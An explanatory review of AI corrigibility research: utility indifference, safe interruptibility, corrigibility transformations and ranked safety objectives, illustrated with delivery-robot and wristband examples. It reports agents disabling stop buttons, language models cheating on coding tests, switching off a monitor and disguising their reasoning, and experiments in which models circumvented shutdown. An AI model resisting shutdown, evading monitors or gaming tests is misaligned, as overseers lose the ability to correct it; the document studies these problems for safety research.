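1. Take all the possible worlds in which the signal gets as far as X. All other worlds keep their original utility.
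2. Group these worlds by their history, so that the worlds in each group E are identical until X happens.
3. Split each group into E₁, where the signal gets through, and E₀, where it doesn't.
4. Calculate U(E₁) and U(E₀), the expected value of u given that the agent is in that part of the group.
5. Leave the worlds in E₀ alone, and give each world ω in E₁ the corrected utility u*(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

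Armstrong defines a utility as indifferent between two sets of worlds if its expected value is the same given either set. Shifting probability from one set to the other then changes nothing. The proof that u* has this property takes one line, because step 5 adds the same constant to every world in E₁:

U*(E₁) = U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀) = U*(E₀).

The worlds in E₁ and E₀ share a history, so the agent cannot learn before X which part it is in. Until X happens, it makes the same decisions regardless of how likely the signal is to get through.

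Suppose the delivery robot has the objective "1 if delivered, minus 0.01 per second", and its owners press the stop button on half of its trips. Left alone, the robot delivers in 60 seconds. If it stops, there is a one in four chance that somebody carries the parcel the rest of the way and it arrives after 80 seconds. Otherwise the trip scores 0.

| What happens after the owners press the button | u | u* |
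|---|---|---|
| Signal blocked, robot delivers in 60 s | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Signal gets through, somebody else delivers after 80 s | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Signal gets through, nobody delivers | 0 | 0.35 |

Here U(E₁) is 0.05 and U(E₀) is 0.4, so the correction is 0.35, and the two corrected values for a stopped robot average 0.4. The robot can also spend ten seconds disabling the button, which guarantees a score of 0.3. Under u, leaving the button alone averages only about 0.225, so the robot disables it. Under u*, leaving the button alone is worth 0.4 whether or not anybody presses it, so disabling it would only waste ten seconds.

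A commenter in the forum discussion *AI indifference through utility manipulation* shows why the groups have to share a history. In the example, an AI values every outcome at 2 except shutdown without a backup, which it values at 0. If it is equally likely to have a backup or not, shutdown averages 1, so a single correction adds 1 to the value of shutdown in both cases. When the AI later learns that it has no backup, shutdown is worth 1 and survival is worth 2, so the AI is no longer indifferent. Correcting each history separately keeps it indifferent, because the correction adds 2 to shutdown without a backup and nothing to shutdown with one.

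The same rule answers another objection from that discussion, that an AI that doesn't mind dying could buy a lottery ticket and arrange its own shutdown if it loses, so that it survives only in worlds where it is rich. If the correction then made death worth as much as survival, the plan would look attractive. But the draw comes before X, so shutdown after a losing ticket is worth the same as survival after a losing ticket, and the AI gains nothing. The commenter who raised the problem accepted this.

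Other readers asked why anyone who could edit the utility function would need the trick, since they could check directly whether the function was good. Armstrong replied that people can know what a function is without knowing which outcomes it will lead to, and that the correction requires only the first. This is a good answer for the formula, but step 2 is harder because somebody has to sort possible worlds by their histories. Armstrong concedes that the AI would do this much better than people, and that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous.

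### A quantum measurement, and an AI that rewrites itself

Mathematically, X could be a coin toss or a future share price. Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays fixed. An AI that examined an ordinary relay might learn that the relay was about to stick, and E₁ and E₀ would then no longer look the same to the AI.

The measurement also keeps the calculation from breaking down. Calculating U(E₀) requires dividing by the probability of E₀. If the AI became certain beforehand that the signal would get through, it would have to divide zero by zero, with unpredictable results. For the same reason, the gate must have some chance, however small, of blocking the signal.

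Armstrong is more worried about AI systems that redesign themselves, including their utility functions. Applying the correction to a function that already has it changes nothing, and every function with this property is indifferent to X. He expects an AI whose function has this property to choose a new function that also has it, as long as the AI has no special reason to drop it. He doesn't prove this, and he gives two ways it could go wrong. Another agent might threaten to blow up any AI that has the correction. Or the AI might keep the correction but place a higher value on rebelling in worlds where the signal never reaches X. People with a simplified version of the utility function can at least check that the averages on both sides still match.

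### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe three things a designer might want from indifference:

- The agent's reward depends on an event, but the agent has no motive to change the event's probability.
- The agent behaves as if an event could never happen, which they call effective disbelief.
- The agent moves smoothly from one reward to another, without resisting the change or preparing for it.

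The paper's example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door it can give someone a wristband marked "18 and over", refuse one, or ask for ID. Later it works at the bar. Half the attendees are adults, and when the robot guesses from looks whether someone is an adult, it is right two times out of three. Staff check the ID of a random 1% of people and correct any wrong wristbands.

At the door, the robot loses 1 point each time it asks for ID and 1 point for each mistake that staff find. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without. Each reward works well alone: the door reward makes the robot give wristbands to people who look adult, and the bar reward makes it serve only people who wear one. When the designer adds the two together, the robot gives everyone a wristband.

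In a group of 600 people, staff check three adults and three minors on average. If the robot goes by looks, staff find two mistakes and 300 people end up with wristbands, so the total is 300 − 2 = 298, or 149/300 per person. If the robot gives everyone a wristband, staff remove three. The robot then loses 3 and sells 597 drinks, so the total is 597 − 3 = 594, or 99/100 per person.

### Riggable and unriggable events

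Wearing a wristband is a riggable event because the robot can change its probability, while being an adult is unriggable. Formally, let I(h) be the probability that the event happened, given the complete record h of what the agent saw and did. The event is unriggable if, at every point, the expected value of I is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. The agent can still learn whether the event happened.

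*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) warns that even an unriggable process can leave room for manipulation. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a robot should value red boxes or blue ones, and the robot can swap the meanings of heads and tails before the toss. Each goal still has a one-half chance, but the robot has reversed which one it will get. The paper calls for a stronger property, uninfluenceability, which requires that only background facts about the world determine the goal. In most cases where anyone would want a stop button, people can modify the learning process while it runs, and the paper says such a process is almost certainly riggable.

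### Four ways to remove the motive

Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual replaces the riggable event with a hypothetical one. The robot is now rewarded for serving people who would have a wristband if it had asked everybody for ID, who are exactly the adults, rather than people who actually have one. The ID policy only defines the reward, so the robot never has to follow it. It would be a poor policy to follow because each request carries a penalty of 1.

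Handing a wristband to someone who looks young no longer makes a later drink more valuable. The designer needs a default policy whose results can be trusted, and the robot needs a model good enough to work out what that policy would have led to. The drawback is that the robot ignores real wristbands, including any that staff give to somebody for a reason unconnected with age.

The causal counterfactual preserves that authority. At the bar, the robot now gains 1 for serving an adult whose ID staff have checked, loses 1 for serving a minor whose ID they have checked, and gets 0 for serving anyone else. After a check, adults always have wristbands and minors never do, whatever the robot did at the door, so its wristband policy cannot affect this part of its reward. The robot usually doesn't know whom staff have checked, but serving someone with a wristband earns it 1 or 0, and serving someone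 without one earns it 0 or -1. It therefore serves people with wristbands and refuses those without, even when staff have overruled its decision at the door.

This works only if the designer can find unriggable events to stand in for the riggable one. The stand-in for "has a wristband" must never be more likely than the lowest probability of a wristband that any policy could produce. It must also be independent of the reward attached to it, and the agent must never be able to rule out both stand-ins. If a robot learned which nights staff made no checks, it would have no reason to obey the wristbands on those nights.

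Effective disbelief relies on a constant reward. If Z is an unriggable event and the agent receives c whenever Z happens, its expected reward is

P(Z) · c + P(not Z) · E[R | not Z].

The agent can affect only the last factor, so it acts as if Z were impossible. Similarly, someone whose winnings and losses are all cancelled if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds. If Z is "staff don't check this person", the robot behaves as though staff checked everyone.

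Armstrong's 2010 method has the same effect. In the forum discussion, he agreed that the AI acts as if the signal were sure to be blocked. A commenter suggested getting this result by setting the AI's probability for X = 1 to zero. Armstrong answered that this would require the AI to believe something false, and that after the signal got through, it would know that an impossible event had occurred. His method changes the AI's values instead, so its beliefs stay accurate.

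*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) applies the idea to an AI that only answers questions and might word its answers to manipulate its readers. A random process occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it, and the AI earns its reward only in those cases, so it answers as if its words will influence nobody. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment after each erasure so that there is a result to score the answer against. They also must not ask a second such AI the same question, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

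The smooth transition uses a corrective reward, which the agent receives at the moment its goal changes:

C = (expected total under the old reward if it stayed) − (expected total under the new reward).

Suppose the delivery robot expects a utility of 5 from continuing to deliver parcels and 20 from its new cleaning job. The correction is −15, so the robot expects 5 whether or not the change happens. If it prepared for cleaning by filling buckets, it might expect 50 from the new job, but the correction would become −45, leaving the total at 5. Until the change, it therefore has no reason to do anything except deliver parcels. Afterwards the correction is already fixed, and the robot cleans. Armstrong's 2015 version requires a bound on the utility the agent can obtain, since the correction would otherwise be undefined.

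At the concert, a correction between the door and the bar cancels whatever the robot expects to earn from drinks, so only the door penalties influence how it gives out wristbands. To calculate the correction, the robot must accurately estimate what it would earn under both rewards.

The table compares the two wristband policies for 600 people, assuming that the robot then does whatever scores best at the bar.

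| Reward | Wristbands by looks | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected sum | 298 | 594 |
| Policy counterfactual | 100 | 98 |
| Causal counterfactual | 1 | 0 |
| Effective disbelief | 1 | 0 |
| Corrective reward | −2 | −3 |

All four methods reverse the ranking, but only by 1 or 2 points in 600 people. Indifference removes the agent's reason to give out too many wristbands, but doesn't give it a reason to give out the right ones. That reason comes mainly from the penalties for mistakes that staff find.

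When the margin between two options is narrow, a slightly inexact correction can change which one the agent chooses. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward, and suggest making that reward more stable by having it cancel slightly less than the whole of the new reward. If the designer leaves 1% of the drink reward in place, going by looks scores −2 + 3 = 1, while giving everyone a wristband scores −3 + 5.97 = 2.97, so the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband. To prevent this, the designer can leave at most about a third of one per cent of the drink reward.

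### One event, and nothing about the outcomes

With any of these corrections, the robot at the concert still serves about 99 of the 300 minors, because a third of them look adult and staff catch only one of those. That is far better than the 297 it serves without a correction, but serving any minor is illegal. The corrections stop the robot from manipulating wristbands but don't make its guesses acceptable.

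The delivery robot's correction is just as narrow. It changes nothing when nobody presses the button, so the fast route through the vase still scores 0.5 and the safe one 0.4. When somebody presses it, the vase could be broken whether or not X happens, and the two cases would still score equally. A designer therefore has to check the acceptability requirement separately, for what the robot does when left running and for the state in which it stops.

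The guarantee does not fully cover even the button. Armstrong points out that an indifferent AI has no reason to protect the button and may take it apart if it needs the materials. The AI also does not become indifferent to people's other ways of stopping it. Suppose that whenever the gate blocks the signal, the owners unplug the robot before it can deliver. U(E₀) is then 0, so a press is worth 0 to the robot, and a trip on which the owners are free to press averages 0.2. If the robot could first spend ten seconds locking them out of the room, it would score 0.3, so it has a reason to stop them from pressing the button even though it is indifferent to whether the signal gets through.

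### Interruptions while an agent is learning

So far the agent has known its objective and planned accordingly. A reinforcement-learning agent can instead learn to avoid interruptions because they lower its rewards during training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns 0. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

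Newspapers described this research as Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the research to several agents learning together, calls that description misleading because fitting a kill switch is easy. The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When someone calls for an interruption, the agent follows an imposed policy, such as "stop moving", with probability θ, and its own policy otherwise. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The probability θ must start below 1, because constant interruptions could keep the agent from exploring, and then rise towards 1.

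Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards these targets, where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state and γ a discount on later rewards:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)
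- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

Once the warehouse robot is outside, its best action is to carry in a box. Q-learning values being outside by that action, even on days when an interruption prevents it. Sarsa uses what the robot actually did, so interruptions drag its estimate down. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also prove that a small change repairs Sarsa: after an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the imposed one. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that this amounts to a corrective reward of

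α · γ · (Q(s′, own action) − Q(s′, imposed action)),

where α is the learning rate. For Q-learning the correction is zero.

The proofs hold only in the limit of infinitely many steps, and they assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. One permitted schedule sets the probability that an attempted interruption succeeds to θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. After a million steps, about 7% of attempts would still fail with c = 1, and about 0.7% with c = 0.1. These failure rates are tolerable when a failure leaves a robot in the rain, but not when it could send the robot over a cliff.

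Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment, but are unsure whether it holds for methods that search directly for a good policy. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, one of several later proposals, Hudson (2025) objects that their approach works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signal.

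Interruptions that the agent knows about in advance are a different problem. If staff stop the warehouse robot at two o'clock every morning, it should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand. But a robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to do so. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

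## What designed indifference leaves open

Utility indifference gives an agent no reason to cause or prevent one event. The owners of a stop button also need the button to keep working and the robot to come to rest safely. If the robot builds any helpers, those must stop when it does.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned these wishes into a list. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. In their simplest case, where the only correction is a shutdown button, a good objective should:

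1. make the agent shut down when somebody presses the button
2. give it no reason to prevent a press
3. give it no reason to press the button itself or get somebody else to
4. make it build helpers and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise leave it pursuing its normal objective, U_N.

They did not know of any objective that met all five. They also rejected the obvious patch of adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalties don't cover. They compared this patch to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

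The list doesn't include the acceptability requirement. Soares and colleagues describe U_N as a first, possibly mistaken, attempt at stating the programmers' goals. If U_N is "1 if delivered, minus 0.01 per second", the delivery robot can satisfy all five items and still drive through the vase if nobody stops it in time. Corrigibility helps the owners only if they notice the problem and press the button before the damage happens.

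### A price for stopping

In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, the programmers either press a button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's score is U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it scores c for shutting down and less for anything else. They prove that if c is too low, the agent will give up some of its score to make the programmers less likely to press the button. If c is too high, it will do the same to make them more likely to press it, and might deliberately do something harmful to frighten them into it.

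Suppose again that the delivery robot scores 0.4 for a normal trip and c for a trip on which its owners press the button, which they do half the time. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.2 + 0.5c. Spending ten seconds disabling the button guarantees a score of 0.3, so the robot does this if c is below 0.2. Spending ten seconds on something alarming that raises the chance of a press to 90% gives an expected score of 0.03 + 0.9c, so the robot does this if c is above 0.425.

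Any c between those limits seems safe, but the range narrows as interference takes less time. If either trick takes only one second, the safe range is 0.38 to 0.4025. Only c = 0.4, the score of an uninterrupted trip, stays safe however little time the tricks take. Soares and colleagues choose c this way for the simple model, and conclude that in general an agent may need to be indifferent to whether anyone presses its button.

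The general version replaces the fixed c with Armstrong's correcting term. After a press, the agent receives its score under a shutdown objective, U_S, plus the best score it expected under U_N, minus the best it expected under U_S. Researchers now believe this version is flawed because of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. The first reason for suspicion is that the correcting term subtracts the best score expected under U_S.

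### The brake nobody needs until the robot stops

Suppose the robot also carries a parking brake, which it uses only when somebody stops it on the ramp by the front door. Leaving the brake at home saves one second, so an uninterrupted trip scores 0.41 instead of 0.4. Without the brake, a stopped robot rolls down the ramp into the vase, which gets a very low score under U_S. But U_S has a minus sign in the correcting term, so that term rises by exactly as much as U_S falls. The robot therefore expects 0.41 whether or not anybody presses the button, and it leaves the brake at home.

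Before a press, the robot gives no weight to anything that matters only after one. It acts like an agent that believes a press is impossible, so it has no use for a brake, the wire from the button, or the receiver that picks up the signal. The same reasoning applies to successors. If the robot can build a helper to carry the parcel upstairs, and can save a second by omitting the helper's stop button, it does so. The correction therefore meets the second and third items on the list but fails the fourth, and it meets the first only if the equipment happens to survive.

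This is unstated indifference again, because nobody judged the brake, the wire or the helper's stop button to be worthless.

Soares and colleagues also warn that an AI can be manipulative without giving anything up to change the odds of a button press. One example is the AI that arranges its own shutdown if its lottery ticket loses. Its plan works if the designer calculates one correction in advance instead of a separate one for each history.

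### Ways around the button

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested several fixes in a series of small games. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. Earlier work had shown that such an AI may choose to shut down when asked, because the request is evidence of what the person wants. Carey used the games to examine what happens if the programmers make a mistake.

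The person's preferences depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In 10% of games, the AI has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, without accounting for the possibility that its formula is wrong. In 5% of games, therefore, the AI has the error and θ is 1, so it causes a loss of 50 whatever the person tells it. Averaged over all games, this loss is 2.5, which is more than the maximum of 2 that the person can gain in any game.

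| Version of the game | What the faulty AI does | Best expected result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may obey a shutdown instruction or ignore it | ignores it | negative |
| The programmers hard-code obedience | shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the AI can avoid the place where the instruction works | avoids it | negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as does the AI without the error | 0 |
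| Shutdown pays what the AI expected at that place, and avoiding it costs a little | shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but avoiding it gains a little | avoids it | negative |

The last two rows use a version of indifference that Carey calls naive because it compensates the AI only once the AI has reached the place where shutdown is possible. Whether this version works depends on a trivial loss or gain. Carey thinks a gain is just as realistic as a loss, because an AI might find another use for the button's parts or computing power.

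A more careful version would make the AI exactly indifferent to avoiding the place too. But then it has no preferred action, and what it does depends on how ties are broken. Carey considers letting the person break them, but objects that the AI would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which leaves little point in giving it any autonomy. The games use one convenient error and made-up payoffs, so they don't indicate how often this would happen. They do show that uncertainty about a person's values doesn't protect against a mistake outside what the AI is uncertain about.

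Soares and colleagues give a similar example. If programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may be very unsure whether opiates or stimulants would do this better, and have a strong incentive to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Two cars on ice

An agent that is indifferent to its own interruption can still gain from another agent's. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) describes two self-driving cars training on a cold track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and correct its reward so that it won't learn to avoid ice, since such habits would slow it down in the real race. Each car then learns to push the other onto the ice. The car that skids loses nothing, because of the correction, and its rival wins.

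Armstrong's solution corrects both rewards at every interruption. Suppose the first car has a 60% chance of winning and the second 40%. If the second forces the first onto the ice, the first car's reward is fixed at 0 and the second is certain to win, for a reward of 1. The correction adds 0.6 to the first car's reward and subtracts 0.6 from the second's, so they end up with 0.6 and 0.4, as before. In general, whenever any agent's reward changes, every agent receives a corrective reward, calculated on the assumption that all the agents respond optimally.

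In a comment on the post, David Manheim objects that this requires the designer to know a great deal about every agent, and that one new agent joining later could break the others' indifference. He also doubts that there is always a single optimal response to calculate from. Another problem is that the second car now expects 0.4 whether it rams its rival or not. Armstrong concludes that neither car will attempt it, but the second car has no reason to prefer driving fairly. If ramming also won it a slightly better line into the next corner, it would prefer to ram, because the correction removes the gain from the interruption but does not make the objective account for the collision itself.

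### Scoring actions as if the agent would refuse

Koen Holtman proposed a balancing term, which an agent adds to its utility function to cancel the expected effect of a goal update. Hudson objects that, much like Orseau and Armstrong's method, it works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal. This requirement is a problem for an agent capable enough to notice its own hardware.

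Hudson's alternative, the corrigibility transformation, starts by giving the agent something its designers would rather it never used, which is a free way to refuse updates. It then has four steps:

1. For every action, predict how well the original goal would do if the agent took that action and refused all updates.
2. Give the agent that prediction as its reward, even if it accepts updates.
3. Add a small bonus δ for accepting.
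4. Pay the whole reward when the agent picks the action, and make it care about nothing later.

For the delivery robot, if a stopped trip scores 0, the result is:

| Action | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse to stop | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Go straight there, stop if told | 0.2 | 0.4 + δ |
| Disable the button first, refuse to stop | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Disable the button first, stop if told | 0.3 | 0.3 + δ |

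Under the original goal, the robot scores higher if it refuses to stop. If the designer only bans refusal, the robot disables the stop button instead. Under the transformed goal, the robot goes straight to its destination and stops if told to. Disabling the button would only waste ten seconds, because the robot's score is already calculated as if nothing will stop it.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no value on the agent's own goal as such, and that it does not reduce performance before the first update, provided that outcomes depend on the agent's actions and not on its goal. No other corrigible goal does better. A further version penalises building agents that are not corrigible, which addresses the fourth item on the list if the designer can say which actions build such agents.

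In one of Hudson's gridworlds, two kinds of tile can send a shutdown signal, and only one is an official channel. The agent should disable the unofficial kind and accept signals from the other. Agents with the transformed goal usually did so, while agents given the ordinary goal, extra rewards for accepting updates, or hard-coded acceptance almost never did. In a second, fruit-picking gridworld, agents given a large reward for updates did about as well overall as agents with the transformed goal, although the rewarded agents sometimes went out of their way to receive an update.

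Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that a model can pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A second model read their reasoning, and Hudson warned them in the instructions that it would shut them down if it found plans to cheat.

| Goal in the instructions | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | no option to | 16.2% |
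| Pass the tests, with an option to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| The transformed version of that goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% is large, but the models read a description of the transformed goal instead of learning it in training, so they may just have been following instructions. Although the models stopped hiding their cheating, the first column shows that they cheated as often as before, which matters more for acceptability.

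The transformation also does not solve the problem in Carey's last game. If the robot can use the button's battery to arrive a second sooner, it scores 0.41 + δ by taking the button apart, which is more than it scores by leaving it alone. It would still accept any instruction to stop, but none can reach it without the button. Hudson recognises the problem in general terms, asking designers to make disrupting the update channel at least slightly disadvantageous to the AI and noting that an AI may prevent its own shutdown as a side effect. The first step carries another risk, because if training only partly succeeds, the designers will have built an agent that has learned how to refuse and sometimes prefers to do so.

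### Putting obedience first

Instead of balancing shutdown against the task, a designer can rank it higher. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate scores, in this order:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in how likely the off switch is to work.
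3. Truthfulness: +1 if every statement it makes is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty based on attainable utility preservation, adapted to an assistant that cannot observe everything.
5. The task, with a value between −B and B.

The total is a weighted sum, but the weights are far enough apart to act like a strict ranking. Suppose B is 1 and the smallest impact that should count is 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval lowers the total by 68 points. Lying, having the greatest possible impact and going from the worst task result to the best could together change it by at most 67.

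Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an assistant following the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth, and pursues the task only within those limits. This directly addresses the brake and the battery, as long as the assistant can predict that removing them would stop the switch from working. In the version with many rounds, every new agent the assistant creates inherits the same five scores.

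The guarantee for many rounds covers only extremely short-sighted assistants. It assumes that each of three safety margins exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. One of those margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is always more than four times the fourth weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The assistant must then value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so the theorem doesn't cover an assistant that plans a long job.

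Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent, so an assistant can have either without the other. To guarantee benefit, he uses Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions. Vigilance depends on what people know, but the truthfulness score rewards silence as much as a complete answer. A robot that asks "May I take the short way?" without mentioning the vase has not lied. The owners approve, and if none of the goals behind the impact penalty involves the vase, the robot breaks it.

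Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for a true ranking. They start from the premise that people want a robot to shut down only when they have asked it to. An objective that adds a fixed value for shutting down to the value of the task cannot express this, because the robot gets the same value whether or not anyone asked, so the value has to depend on the instruction. They make obeying infinitely more valuable than evading, so that no amount of task reward can compensate for evading. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, because no finite number of small gains adds up to the larger one.

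They also prove two results about how a robot learns what people want. First, if people are only roughly rational, a robot stays under their supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about their values. Second, someone who must choose between two options she cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently the next time. The robot avoids that mistake if it records that she has a preferential gap between the options.

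The infinite value brings back the problem with strict priority, because a robot would spend all day checking its microphone to become very slightly surer of hearing an instruction to stop. Uncertainty about other things would not remove Carey's sign error either. The ranking helps with that error only if the programmers have implemented that one rule correctly, which is at least a smaller job than getting every value right.

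### No preference between a long run and a short one

Elliott Thornley, who defended incomplete preferences against money pumps, also uses them to address shutdown resistance. Thorstad (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley first proves that, under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The conditions include transitive preferences, planning backwards from the last choice, and not caring about button-tampering in itself. A useful agent will usually have a preference one way or the other.

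Thornley's solution is to remove the agent's preference about when it is shut down. The agent may prefer one history to another only if the two have the same length. Earlier shutdown makes a history shorter, so the agent has no preference between being shut down now and later. But it still prefers more deliveries to fewer when choosing between histories of the same length.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents for this in gridworlds where they collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. Two measures describe the result. If p(l) is the probability that the agent's game has length l,

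neutrality = −Σ p(l) · log₂ p(l)

usefulness = Σ p(l) · (coins expected at length l) / (most coins possible at length l).

With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that indifference to run length makes agents worse at their jobs, because a longer run is often better. Suppose a robot can make one delivery on its current battery, or recharge and make 100. A perfectly neutral robot recharges half the time and averages 50.5 deliveries. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares it only with the best result for each run length. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax and notes that it has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

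Hudson's safety objection is that an agent that plans separately for each length gives full attention to the case in which it survives a shutdown command, even if that case is extremely unlikely. The neutrality measure also affects acceptability. If a perfectly neutral agent gives up nothing by delaying shutdown, it has no reason to prefer either option and delays half of the time, although its owners wanted it never to do so.

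### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What the agent is indifferent to | What somebody must know | An unacceptable outcome it still tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting term (Armstrong) | whether anyone presses the button | expected scores with and without a press, for each history | the robot leaves its brake at home, or builds a helper with no stop button |
| Joint correction (Armstrong) | changes to any agent's reward | every agent's expected reward and best response | one car rams another when this costs it nothing |
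| Balancing term (Holtman) | whether its goal changes | the expected effect of the change, in a description without the agent or the signal | harm done under the goal before anyone changes it |
| Corrigibility transformation (Hudson) | what an update would do to its original goal | how each action would turn out if the agent refused updates, and which channels are official | the robot takes the button apart for its battery |
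| Five ranked scores (Nayebi) | task results that would cost it any of the four safety scores | accurate measures of all five | the owners approve a plan without hearing about the vase |
| Infinite priority for instructions (Benavoli and colleagues) | task results that would require disobedience | what the person has instructed | a broken vase, if nobody says stop in time |
| Preferences only within one length (Thornley) | nothing, but it has no preference between histories of different lengths | how long each history lasts | the agent delays shutdown half of the time |

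Every proposal in the table can also allow bad outcomes during normal operation, because each takes the main goal as given. Nayebi's low-impact score is a partial exception. The proposals also require designers to know very different things. The corrections require measuring the expected score of every action, which is more than most designers can do, but a designer who can only tell whether the off switch works could still use Nayebi's second score.

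### Does the problem need solving?

Thorstad disputes how researchers pose the problem. He argues that the version that matters for arguments about human extinction concerns AI systems whose actions would cause a catastrophe and which people have asked to stop, but most of the theory leaves out the request. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks, both because it cares about people's wishes and because the request is evidence that something is wrong.

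The distinction is good, and Benavoli and colleagues build their solution on it. But it assumes an agent whose values are roughly right, and people want a stop button mainly for agents whose values are wrong, such as Carey's faulty AI, which received the request and ignored it. Thorstad replies that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must defend the claim that an AI would be so badly wrong, and that an AI can fail to do everything people want without being nearly that bad.

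Thorstad applies the same standard to the evidence. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, 13 language models worked through maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Asking them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4, and telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and that we can learn little about catastrophes from a study in which nothing harmful was at stake.

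### Stop requests in the middle of a task

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) address the worry about unclear instructions. They take a recording of an AI agent at work, insert a stop request partway through, and observe what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that confirms who sent the request. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and real developers' conversations from SWE-chat. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the budget was nearly spent.

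The table gives the percentage of requests that each model failed to obey. The last column shows how many times out of 32 the model stopped for a fake request hidden in a file or query result.

| Model | SWE-bench, with signature check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
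| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 | 12 |
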